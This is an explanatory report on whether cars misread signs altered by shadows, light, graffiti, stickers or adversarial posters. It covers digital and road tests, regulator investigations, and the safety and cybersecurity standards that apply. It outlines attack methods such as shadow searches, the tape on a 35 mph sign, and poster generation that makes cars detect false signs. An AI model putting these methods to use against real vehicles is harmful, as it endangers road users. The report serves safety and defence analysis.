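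Bright patches can cause errors too. In *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched for the position and radius of a circle of light that would make a classifier misread a sign. They trained a small network to imitate how light changes a sign's appearance, because just raising the lightness gave unrealistic results. In digital tests with up to 400 queries to the classifier, the attack succeeded on 72% to 87% of daytime images and 90% to 99% of night-time images, depending on the classifier. They then lit four signs in use on their campus, with a round mirror by day and a flashlight by night, and the classifier misread all four in both conditions. They report these as examples and give no success rate over a car's whole approach to the sign.

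The circles may be relevant to trees because sunlight coming through small gaps between leaves makes roundish bright spots. In a comparison of shapes on the US signs, circles succeeded in 63.2% of cases, against 29.5% to 50.5% for ellipses and polygons. On the German signs, ellipses did about as well as circles. Hsiao and colleagues suggest that perfect circles are rare in training images. However, they tested a single bright circle on an evenly lit sign, and a sign under a tree has many spots at once.

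### Shadows over a whole approach

A shadow has to fool the classifier in most of the pictures from one approach to defeat a vote across frames. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, tested this with sequences from the German collection, each with 30 pictures of one sign taken from a moving car. They used a genetic algorithm to search for one shadow, with a fixed shape and darkness, that would work across the whole sequence. The algorithm keeps the better half of the candidate shadows, then combines and slightly alters them to produce new ones.

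The success rate depends on how many of the 30 pictures the classifier has to get wrong before the attack counts as a success:

| Wrong pictures required | Triangular shadow | Four-sided shadow |
|---|---|---|
| At least 17 of 30 | 84.2% of sequences | 87.5% |
| At least 27 of 30 | 64.2% | 68.3% |
| At least 29 of 30 | 52.3% | 56.9% |

The bottom row is the most informative for a car that takes a vote across frames. The correct label might still win with 17 wrong pictures, because the wrong labels may differ from each other, but it has almost no chance with 29. So for about half of the sequences, looking at the sign repeatedly would not have helped.

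This work was also tested only digitally, on a single classifier, and its simulated shadow changes size unrealistically. The researchers crop every picture to the sign and enlarge it to a standard size, so a real shadow would cover the same part of the sign in every picture. Their shadow instead grows during the sequence, for example from 60% to 100% of its full size. It is not clear whether a shadow that stays the same size relative to the sign would work better or worse.

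Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, compared the effects of shadows, patches of light and simulated obstructions on two collections of sign images, again only digitally. The most robust networks, especially against shadow and light, contained a spatial transformer, which learns to crop and straighten the sign before the rest of the network classifies it. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) uses the search of Zhong and colleagues to add simulated shadows to Street View photographs of real signs.

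Shadows can also fool networks that the search never used, though less reliably. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) tested four more modern networks on shadow images made to fool the two 2017 designs. Their accuracy fell from 96–99% on clean images to 57–71% on the shadowed ones. Two manufacturers with different software would therefore share some of these errors, but probably not most of them.

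Vision-language models did better in another digital test, which MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*. After extra training on German signs, six such models classified 79% to 91% of the shadow images correctly, compared with 56% and 23% for two conventional classifiers. Even 91% would be a poor score for a car, but these images were found by searching for errors and are far harder than ordinary shaded signs.

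### Worst case and average case

A success rate of 98.23% means that for 98% of the test pictures, the search found at least one triangular shadow that caused an error. It doesn't measure how often a classifier misreads signs under the shadows that actually occur, which is what someone deciding whether to trust a car near trees needs to know.

These are two different averages. Let x be a picture of a sign, y its correct label, s a shadow and f the classifier:

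> average-case error: the share of pairs (x, s) for which f(x with s) ≠ y, when s occurs as often as it does on real roads  
>
> worst-case error: the share of pictures x for which f(x with s) ≠ y for at least one permitted s

Suppose a classifier misreads each sign under one in a hundred shadows, and all shadows are equally common. Its average-case error is then 1%, but its worst-case error is 100%, because every sign has a shadow that causes an error. A search for harmful shadows gives only a lower bound on the worst-case error, since it may miss some, and it cannot give the average-case error.

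The search results do, however, hint at how common harmful triangles are. When the search succeeded against LISA-CNN at average darkness, it needed only 91 queries on average, so harmful triangles can't be extremely rare for that classifier. Their frequency can't be estimated as 1 in 91, though, because the search uses failed attempts to choose later triangles.

Average-case benchmarks are much more reassuring. For *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) built a collection of more than two million sign images from Belgian street videos and a simulator, using video-effects software to add 12 kinds of difficulty at five levels each. They simulated shadows with vertical dark lines across the whole image. Accuracy fell only slightly as the shadows deepened, while corrupted video compression cut it by at least 30% even at the mildest level.

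Detection shows a similar pattern. In *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019), shadow was the least harmful condition and reduced detection performance by about 16%. Snow, haze and rain reduced it by at least 48%, and overexposure by more than 80%.

These benchmarks don't settle the question for real trees either. Their averages cover only the shadows their makers chose to draw, and vertical lines look more like the shadow of a fence than that of a tree. The classifiers in *CURE-TSR* were also simple, and the most advanced had only two convolutional layers. Temel and colleagues regard adversarial examples as inherently different from realistic conditions, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

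A classifier that handles typical shadows well can still fail on the worst ones. Zhong and colleagues retrained both classifiers on pictures with random triangular shadows, and accuracy on clean images barely changed. The search for a shadow that fools the classifier then needed many more queries, but it still succeeded on about 59% of the US images and 74% of the German ones.

### Signs in real shade

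The shade of a tree looks different from a single triangle or a row of vertical lines. *ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for finding shadows in overhead images, puts the dappled shade under trees in a separate category from the shadows of buildings and those of poles and wires.

Tree shadows also have softer edges. The sun is a disc about half a degree wide, so a shadow's edge blurs more the further the object is from the sign. The blur is about 5 cm wide for a branch 5 m away, compared with about 1 cm for a piece of cardboard 1 m away. A twig 1 cm thick at 5 m blocks only about a quarter of the direct sunlight. Twigs and leaves therefore tend to cast fainter, blurrier shadows than the ones in the experiments. The results for different values of k suggest that fainter shadows are less dangerous, but a thick branch or a dense clump of leaves can still cast a dark one.

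More complicated shapes, however, make the attack more likely to succeed. When Zhong and colleagues let the polygon have nine sides, the attack's success rate on the German signs rose from 90.80% to 97.59%. Dappled shade can take far more shapes than a nine-sided polygon, so its worst case could be just as bad, even if any particular harmful pattern is unlikely to occur.

The direct way to settle this is to photograph signs in natural shade and count the recognition errors. Existing sign collections already include such photographs, and *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) shows examples from a German and a US collection next to artificial shadows. But Temel and colleagues point out that these collections usually have no labels for difficult conditions, so their overall accuracy figures don't separate out the shaded signs. Adding those labels would take fairly little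 work.

The closest thing to such a measurement is a small student project at MIT, Soza and Lu's *Proficiency of Machine-Vision Systems in Identifying Road Signs in Non-Optimal Conditions*. They took 64 photographs in Cambridge of 12 signs obscured by shadow, foliage or other obstacles. They tested the version of LISA-CNN that Zhong and colleagues had trained on random shadows, and dropped nine photographs of a sign type that was not among its categories. Forty-seven people also did the task, with half a second to look at each photograph.

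People identified 92.9% of the signs correctly. The detector found only 72% of the signs, and the classifier got 88.9% of those right, so the complete system read about 64% of all the signs correctly. When the students cropped the missed signs by hand, the classifier got all of them right, which brought the total to 92%.

This suggests that ordinary shade and leaves are a smaller problem for a classifier than the search results might imply, and that finding the sign may be the weaker step. But the project is far too small to support a safety claim. It did not separate the effects of shadow and foliage, or compare them with clear views of the same signs. Soza and Lu also caution that the detector may have failed because their photographs were taken from different angles and distances than its training images, which came mostly from vehicle cameras. Researchers still lack a large set of shaded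 signs filmed from cars at different times of day, with the same signs in even light for comparison.

### How long a harmful shadow lasts

A tree's shadow moves across a sign during the day, and simple geometry shows how fast. The sun's direction changes by 360 degrees in 24 hours, which is 0.25 degrees or about 0.0044 radians a minute. For a branch 5 m from the sign:

> speed of the shadow = 5 m × 0.0044 per minute ≈ 2.2 cm per minute  
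> time to cross a 75 cm sign = 75 cm ÷ 2.2 cm per minute ≈ 34 minutes

This assumes that the branch is still, the 5 m is measured along the sunlight, the sun shines almost straight at the face of the sign, and a narrow shadow crosses it from side to side. If the light is slanted, the shadow can move faster, up to twice as fast when the sun is 60 degrees from face-on. A wide shadow takes longer to clear the sign. Wind can shift a thin branch by several centimetres in a second, which matters more than the sun's motion over such a short time.

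The harmful part of those 34 minutes may be short. Zhong and colleagues simulated the moving sun for eight German speed limit signs, each with a fixed object 1 m in front of it, and the errors lasted from tens of seconds to several minutes. In one case, the classifier labeled a 30 km/h sign as 80 for two minutes and then as 20 for 45 seconds. With the same geometry, the shadow of an object 5 m away moves five times as fast, so the same shift would take about half a minute.

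A car approaching at 50 km/h takes about seven seconds to reach the sign, and the shadow moves about a quarter of a centimetre in that time. In still air, the shadow is therefore as steady as a sticker for that car. In a breeze, the labels may change from frame to frame, so voting has a better chance of removing the error.

The same shadow can return the next day because the sun is in almost the same place at the same time of day. Around the equinoxes, the sun's height at a given time changes by about 0.4 degrees a day, which shifts the shadow of a branch 5 m away by about 3.5 cm. Around the solstices, the shadow stays within about 3 cm for three weeks. A harmful pattern might therefore appear for only a day or two in March but recur on every sunny day for much of June, unless the leaves grow or someone prunes the tree.

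Shared software adds to the problem, because cars with the same cameras and network receive nearly the same picture of a shaded sign and so tend to make the same mistake. Human drivers mostly misread signs independently, so if one gets it wrong, the next will probably get it right. If 600 cars with the same system pass the sign each hour, about five will pass during a harmful half-minute every sunny day. But the repetition also makes the error easier to find, if the company records where its cars' cameras disagree with the map and compares those records across the fleet.

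A short road test would probably miss it. A test car that passes the sign once, at a random moment in ten hours of daylight, has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of arriving in that half-minute.

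## Do production cars and robotaxis misread altered signs?

Some production cars misread altered signs. In the largest public test, most published methods for hiding a sign failed on most of the cars. In another test, a newer method that makes cars detect signs that aren't there worked on almost every drive. Neither test included a robotaxi. The evidence on robotaxis is indirect and comes from their design and their record on the road.

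### Four cars on a rooftop

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they said only that the cars were among five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gave the team five combinations of car and sign type.

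The team had no access to the networks inside the cars, so it searched for patterns that worked on two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested whether they would also fool the cars. It used three hiding attacks: a version of the 2017 sticker method later adapted to detectors (RP2), a 2019 method called SIB, and the 2022 method from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (FTE). The code was not public, so the team rebuilt all three methods. On the original detectors, the rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals, or better.

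The researchers set up a stop sign and a 25 mph sign on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. They drove towards each altered sign from about 50 m away at 5 mph, three times for every combination of attack, detector, car and sign. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign on passing it. Every car displayed the unaltered signs on every run.

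| Attack | Success on unfamiliar detectors, as first published | Combinations that worked on the production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car on all three runs. That car still recognised every altered speed limit sign. FTE had the best published record, including a success on a production car in 2021, but it did not work on any of these four cars.

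The attacks' overall success rate on the cars was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original publications. However, the published rates are mostly shares of video frames, while the rate for the cars is a share of whole drives, and an attack can succeed in many frames but few drives.

The sample is also small. An attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row one time in eight, so the 28 failures don't prove that each car is immune to each attack. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. They added up the total sales of the five brands, which assumes that one model represents everything its brand sells.

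### Signs that stay in memory

While investigating the low success rate, the team noticed that a stop sign stayed on one car's display until the car had passed the sign. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past where it had been. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it.

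On every run, three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a minute. The speed limit appeared on the display when the car passed the spot where the sign had been, and the stop sign disappeared from the display at that point. These cars evidently use spatial memorisation, which means they store the sign by its position.

Because such a car remembers the signs it detects, an attack that makes it see a nonexistent sign has to work only once, while an attack that hides a real sign has to work at every moment when the car could detect and store it.

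Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. The fourth car, which read only stop signs, no longer had the sign in memory after 20 seconds, yet it resisted all six versions of the attacks. Its network may differ too much from the public detectors for the attacks to work, but the researchers couldn't inspect it to check.

### From frames to whole drives

Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 90% of frames, and the car needs only one good frame to store the sign. Another attack invents a sign in 10% of frames. If a car takes 20 frames on its approach and each frame is independent of the others, then:

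> the first attack hides the sign in all 20 frames: 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12, or 12% of drives  
> the second attack invents a sign in at least one frame: 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88% of drives

The attack that looks nine times stronger frame by frame is about seven times less likely to succeed over a whole drive.

Real frames are not independent. At 50 km/h, a car that records 30 images a second moves less than half a metre between images. The sign, sticker and light stay the same, so an attack that works in one frame will probably work in the next. If each attack worked in either all 20 frames or none, the two attacks would succeed in 90% and 10% of drives. The true figures lie between these and the figures for fully independent frames. For example, if the 20 frames behave like four independent groups, the attacks succeed in about 66% and 34% of drives.

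Wang and colleagues deal with this by counting chances to memorise the sign instead of frames. They divide the approach into n equal stretches of road and measure the attack's success rate f in each:

> whole-drive success of a hiding attack = product over all stretches of fᵢ^(m/n)  
> whole-drive success of an appearing attack = 1 − product over all stretches of (1 − fᵢ)^(m/n)  
> m = d / (v · t)

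Here d is the distance at which the car normally first detects the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a sign, so m is the number of separate chances the car gets. With five chances and a success rate of 50% at each, a hiding attack succeeds on about 3% of drives and an appearing attack on about 97%. The formula still requires the chances to be independent, which is more plausible for moments up to a second apart than for neighbouring frames.

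The team applied this to the three hiding attacks, using new outdoor measurements on the detectors for which each attack was designed:

| Attack | Average success per frame | Calculated success per drive |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

SIB also has an appearing version, which makes the system detect a sign that isn't there. It succeeded in only about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but its calculated success rate over a whole drive is higher, at 87.6% compared with 45.1%.

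The calculation makes the rooftop results less reassuring, partly because the slow test speed probably favoured the cars. At the test speed of 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m, so if it needs one second to store a sign, it gets about 22 attempts. At a road speed of 30 mph, it gets fewer than four. An attack with a 90% chance of defeating each attempt would then hide the sign on about 9% of drives at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph.

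The other concerns timing, because the test counted a stop sign as recognised if the car detected it at any point before passing it. RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 m but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m. By this definition, the attack fails if the car first detects the sign 8 m away. But a car braking firmly from 30 mph needs about 15 m to stop, so it would end up in the middle of the junction. A better measure would be whether the car detects the sign in time to stop.

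Neither formula covers a car that mistakes one sign for another. Wang and colleagues explain that the result then depends on whether a later reading replaces the one in memory. If it does, a speed limit sign has to fool the car only on the last stretch before the car passes it. If it doesn't, it has to fool the car at the first reading, when the sign is still far away and looks small.

### Posters that cars read as signs

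An appearing attack doesn't have to touch a real sign, but older ones looked like coloured noise and would have attracted attention. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called DiffSign that produces posters resembling logos or street art. Two of the researchers also worked on the rooftop study.

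DiffSign uses a text-to-image model to generate a picture. A sign detector scores how strongly the picture registers as the target sign, and a second model scores how well it matches a description that leaves out the features people use to recognise that sign. DiffSign then adjusts the text-to-image model's inputs to improve both scores and repeats the process. The final picture keeps enough of the target sign's shape and colouring for the detector to register the sign, but people mostly see a decoration.

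The team printed posters 60 cm square and filmed them outdoors in sun, cloud and darkness, from up to 30 m away and at several angles. YOLO v5, the detector used in the search, reported the target sign in 83.3% of frames overall. When the target was a 5 km/h limit sign, the rate was at least 96% in all three lighting conditions. When it was a stop sign, the rate fell from 85.4% in sun to 47.8% at night.

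They then tried the posters on two production cars from leading brands, aiming to make one read a 5 km/h limit and the other a "children crossing" warning. They drove past each poster ten times in each arrangement, with the poster ahead of the car or off to one side, and moved the car away between runs to clear its memory. An observer in the back seat watched the displays, which showed the false sign on 97% of the drives.

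This result counts whole drives, so it needs no correction for memory. It also fits the calculation, in which making a car detect a sign that isn't there is much easier than hiding a real one. But it is only loosely comparable with the rooftop test, which used different attacks and target signs. The researchers also recorded only what the display showed, not whether either car slowed down. In a driving simulator, a car stopped for the false stop sign made with DiffSign on all ten runs but for none of the posters made with three earlier methods, apparently because its detector registered the DiffSign poster from further away.

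The posters were only moderately inconspicuous. Of 121 people shown images, 21% took the DiffSign ones for the real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. But only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. Even so, a passer-by who finds a poster odd has no reason to suspect that a car will read it as a speed limit.

### The 35 that became 85

In 2020 the security company McAfee published the best-known test on production cars. It used a Tesla Model S and a Model X, both from 2016, which read signs with a camera system from the supplier Mobileye. The researchers began with several stickers designed using their own classifier and removed them one by one, until a single short piece of black tape was enough to make the cars display a 35 mph limit as 85.

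The misreading could also make the car accelerate. If the driver switched on adaptive cruise control in a particular way, the car adopted the displayed limit as its set speed and began to speed up. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reported that both cars sped up by 50 mph. But by McAfee's own account, the driver in the demonstration braked well before the car reached 85 mph.

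Both companies had several months' notice, and neither announced plans to fix the cars already on the road. The same attack failed on a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newer camera, although McAfee describes that testing as very limited. Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape* also reports that the attack seemed to work only on the older camera. Teslas built at the time no longer used Mobileye cameras and didn't appear to read signs.

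The experiment therefore tested only one generation of hardware, and we can't infer from it how a car sold in 2026 would read the same sign. It does show how a small error in reading a sign can make a car speed up when another feature uses the reading without checking it. It also shows that a simple alteration can be enough. The final version looked like ordinary wear, and many people who saw the sign didn't notice that anyone had altered it.

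### Errors on ordinary roads

Production cars misread many unaltered signs. New cars in the European Union must have intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which works out the current limit and warns a driver who exceeds it. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, checked three such systems on real roads. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that the worst, in an MG ZS, showed the correct limit over 91.3% of the distance driven, just above the EU's approval threshold, but at only 74.3% of the points where the limit changed. The best, in a BMW i5, scored 98.39% by distance and 90.3% at changes, according to Auto Express.

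This gap arises for the same reason as the gap between frames and drives. Suppose a car passes 12 limit changes on a 30 km trip, gets four of them wrong and corrects itself after 500 m each time. It shows the wrong limit for 2 km in total, so it scores 93% by distance but only 67% by changes. The percentage by changes is closer to what a driver notices. Autonomous Vehicle International points out that the EU's distance-based measure can overlook performance at limit changes.

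Auto Express also quotes a Thatcham expert who said that the third car, a Tesla Model Y, had trouble with LED signs and with rural roads where its map data was weaker. The scores therefore mix camera errors with map errors, and they include no separate figure for signs with graffiti, stickers or shade. They do provide a rough background error rate. If a good system gets one change in ten wrong on ordinary roads, finding the extra errors that graffiti causes would take a large survey.

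### What investigators have found

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated about 695,000 Tesla cars from 2021 and 2022 after owners reported "phantom braking", or braking for no apparent reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) describes the typical complaint as a loss of 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many owners reported sunshine and shadows on the road.

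The cars stayed in their lanes, and NHTSA identified no collisions. Some of the data was consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla updated the software in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 because of the "low demonstrated hazard", but added that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

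These complaints concern shadows on the road surface, and nobody has linked them to a shaded sign. They are weak evidence even about road shadows, because much highway driving is in sunshine and the record has no comparison of braking on shaded and unshaded roads.

A second investigation concerns traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. The most common complaints were that cars ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes, and some involved cars trying to turn the wrong way onto a road despite wrong-way signs. Several incidents occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, as one would expect of cars that share software. The record does not mention paint, stickers or shadows on any sign.

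In March 2026, the regulator also stepped up an inquiry into crashes in glare, fog and dust, which now covers about 3.2 million Teslas. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the problem as failing to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver. The same problem would matter for shaded or dirty signs, since a car can only compensate for a poor view if it detects it.

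There is less evidence about robotaxis. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed posted limits in school zones, according to AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones*. The petition relies on one complaint to the regulator, three social media reports and some videos. Even if the allegation is true, the cause could be a missed sign, an outdated map or planning software that allows speeds above the posted limit.

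None of these records attributes a crash to an altered sign. That is somewhat reassuring, given how many cars now read signs and how common graffiti is, but such a crash would be hard to identify from them. From outside, a car that misread a stop sign looks the same as one that read it and failed to stop. To tell them apart, investigators need the car's images and sign readings from the last few seconds before the crash, and the public rarely sees either. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reported that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility inquiry were either fully redacted or requests from Tesla for redaction.

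### How much the map and other sensors help

The danger is arguably smallest for a robotaxi at a permanent stop sign. Even if a sticker makes the camera misread the sign, the map still records it and lidar can still detect it. If the car entered the junction by mistake, it could still detect crossing traffic and brake. An attack would have to defeat several of these safeguards at once, and no published road test has shown a sticker doing so.

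This argument applies much less to the cars that people own, where the driver is the main safeguard. For 12 of the 13 brands with sign recognition, Wang and colleagues found no evidence in manuals or websites that the function uses anything besides the camera. But manuals may leave such details out, and the Thatcham results show that at least one car uses map data for speed limits. Wang and colleagues' own test can't show whether the cars used map data, because no map would include a temporary sign on a rooftop.

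Sensing cross traffic helps only if the car can see the other vehicle in time. Many junctions have a stop sign because a wall, a hedge or a row of parked cars blocks the view. If the crossing road becomes visible only 10 m before the junction, a car travelling at 30 mph can't stop before it, however good its sensors are. The car has to start slowing before it can detect any cross traffic, and only the sign or a map indicates that it should.

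Speed limits are even harder to confirm, because lidar can't measure them and the map may be out of date. The speed of surrounding traffic can be used to roughly check for an absurd reading, such as 85 in a town, but it doesn't help much in deciding between 30 and 40.

A map and lidar could both help a car detect a fake stop sign printed on a poster. The map would show no stop sign there, and a poster without the reflective coating of a real sign would return much less laser light. But temporary stop signs at roadworks are also missing from the map, and the car has to obey them. Making the car ignore every unmapped sign would therefore remove most of the risk from posters but create a new risk for road workers.

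The stop arm on an American school bus is an extreme case of the same problem. The sign moves with the bus, so a map can't show where it will be. Lidar can detect the bus, but the duty to stop comes from the arm and the flashing lights, and the child they protect may still be hidden behind the bus. Some of Waymo's cars, which have maps, lidar and radar, have still driven past school buses with unaltered signs.

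## Is a defaced or shaded sign a safety fault, an attack or a maintenance problem?

The same misreading can fall under different rules, depending on what changed the sign. If a driverless car fails to recognise a stop sign, the cause could be a tree's shadow, a vandal's tag, or a sticker designed to fool the car. Safety engineers treat the shadow and the tag as conditions the car should handle. The sticker also concerns cybersecurity specialists, although their rules are mainly about hacking. The road owner can clean off the tag and the sticker, but not the shadow.

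### When nothing in the car is broken

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, deals with systems that malfunction. It covers a loose camera cable or a software bug that deletes a sign from the car's memory. But if the camera takes a good picture of a shaded sign and the network runs as designed but misreads it, nothing has malfunctioned. A scope statement for an earlier edition, published by BSI, the British standards body, explicitly excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems. ISO 26262 therefore does not cover any of the three cases, unless a fault makes the misreading worse.

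ISO 21448, a separate standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise without a fault. It deals with "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in a system's specification or limits to its performance. When a triggering condition exposes an insufficiency, the car behaves dangerously. Harm follows if someone is in the way and nobody can regain control in time. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead.

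The tree's shadow fits this description well. The shadow is the triggering condition, and the classifier's sensitivity to it is the insufficiency.

A sign painted by a vandal seems to belong in the safety analysis for the same reason as a dirty one, because ISO 21448 covers the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including "passive infrastructure", which is a fair description of a road sign. Graffiti is slightly harder to classify than dirt because the standard excludes "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use". But this exclusion doesn't seem to apply to a vandal, who isn't using the car's system.

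The designed sticker is different because the standard excludes cybersecurity threats. But the weakness it exploits is still an insufficiency, and dirt or a torn advertisement might expose it too. A manufacturer that learns of the weakness from an attack would have little excuse for leaving it out of the safety analysis.

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The manufacturer has to evaluate the known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers can easily list "stop sign in shade" as a scenario, but they won't know about the particular pattern a branch casts at 8:40 on a June morning until a car meets it or they search for it. Zhong and colleagues designed their shadow search as an attack, but it could also help safety engineers find these unknown scenarios.

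The standard leaves the manufacturer to decide how much risk is acceptable. ISO suggests deriving a limit from traffic statistics, such as one accident per X km, and then setting a test target, such as Y hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. It gives no values for X or Y.

ISO's newer *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adds guidance for systems that use AI. It covers unsafe behaviour caused by insufficient outputs as well as by errors in the AI system. Its chapters cover topics such as designing and checking datasets, collecting data from cars in use, and retraining. A manufacturer that follows it would have to consider whether its data includes enough shaded and painted signs. No chapter is devoted to attacks, though a sticker designed as an attack could come up in robustness testing. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, so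 it may change soon.

### How a hazard analysis rates a missed stop sign

ISO 26262 prescribes a method for rating hazards. The analyst combines a hazard with a driving situation, as Kugler Maag, a consultancy, explains with the example of headlights that go out on a winding country road at night. The analyst then rates the combination on three scales, which Intertek, a testing company, and Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* set out:

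| Scale | What it measures | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly someone could be hurt | S0 (no injury) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal) |
| Exposure | How often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm | E0 (practically never) to E4 (high probability) |
| Controllability | Whether the people involved could avoid the harm | C0 (controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control) |

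For a missed stop sign, the driving situation is a junction with crossing traffic. A side impact at 50 km/h can kill, so the severity is S3. In a city where most trips include a stop sign, exposure is E4.

Controllability depends on who is driving. Kugler Maag explains that analysts judge it by what average drivers can do, and sometimes by what others can do, such as a pedestrian who could jump out of the way. With driver assistance, an attentive driver can brake, so an analyst might choose C1. In a driverless car, only people outside it could react, and a driver on the crossing road may have less than a second to do so, so C3 is more realistic.

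The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D, the most demanding. The standard uses a table, but for classes above zero, adding the numbers gives the same answer. A total of 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D:

> with an attentive driver: S3 + E4 + C1 → 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, ASIL B  
> with no driver: S3 + E4 + C3 → 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, ASIL D

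Removing the driver raises the rating by two levels even though the camera, the network and the sign are the same. The ratings are illustrative, and the C1 rating may be generous because drivers may not always watch the road. UNECE, the United Nations body behind many vehicle rules, requires drivers using assistance systems to do so at all times.

An Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) sets how rigorously engineers must guard against faults, so it doesn't directly apply when a car misreads a sign without a fault. It also can't distinguish between the three cases, because the exposure rating used to set it measures how often the car approaches a stop sign, not how often the sign has paint on it.

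To decide whether the risk is acceptable under ISO 21448, an engineer also needs to know how common the artefact is. A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on this:

> 1 in 200 stop signs has a troublesome artefact  
> the car misreads 1 in 20 of those signs  
> the map and other safeguards fail to correct 1 in 50 of those misreadings  
> crossing traffic is present in 1 in 10 of the remaining cases  
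>
> 1/200 × 1/20 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1 dangerous event in 2 million approaches

A fleet of 3,000 cars that each pass 100 stop signs a day makes 300,000 approaches a day, so it would have a dangerous event about once a week. If only 1 in 2,000 signs had such an artefact, the events would be about two months apart. Nobody has published good figures for the first two lines, so a manufacturer that claims the risk is acceptable would have to measure them.

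### Does a sticker on a sign count as a cyberattack?

Two cybersecurity documents matter here. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), or ISO/SAE 21434, is a voluntary standard, while UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), or R155, is binding in countries that apply it. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, describes the two as closely related on its page *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

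Neither document mentions attacks that change only a road sign, so the answer depends on their definitions. ISO/SAE 21434 defines an attack as a set of deliberate actions to realise a threat, and its definition of cybersecurity includes protecting a vehicle's functions. Someone who puts a sticker designed to fool cars on a sign acts deliberately, makes the car misread the sign and endangers road users. But the standard applies to the vehicle's own electronics and excludes external systems, such as a company's servers. It is probably best read as covering the car's vulnerability to an altered sign, but not the sign itself.

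These definitions exclude the shadow because nobody made it deliberately. They also seem to exclude the tag, because the vandal wasn't trying to threaten a vehicle. Whether the same paint counts as an attack would therefore depend on the painter's motive, which neither the car nor an engineer can determine from its camera images.

UNECE defines cybersecurity more narrowly in R155, as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A sticker on a sign doesn't touch any component. R155 also has an annex of threats that every manufacturer must consider, and three entries come close:

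| Entry in the annex | Why it might cover a sticker | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting information from an untrusted source | A sign with a sticker on it is an untrustworthy source | The entry concerns communication channels, and the remedy is to verify messages |
| Interference with wireless systems or sensors | A camera is a sensor | The entry concerns external connections, and the remedy is to secure remote access |
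| Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | A sticker changes what the camera records | The entry concerns physical tampering with systems |

The last entry fits best. Its example is someone using a magnet to mislead a sensor connected to the gearbox. The magnet changes the signal that the sensor measures and leaves the electronics intact, much as a sticker on a sign does with a camera. But someone can put a sticker on a sign without having access to the car, which the magnet attack requires.

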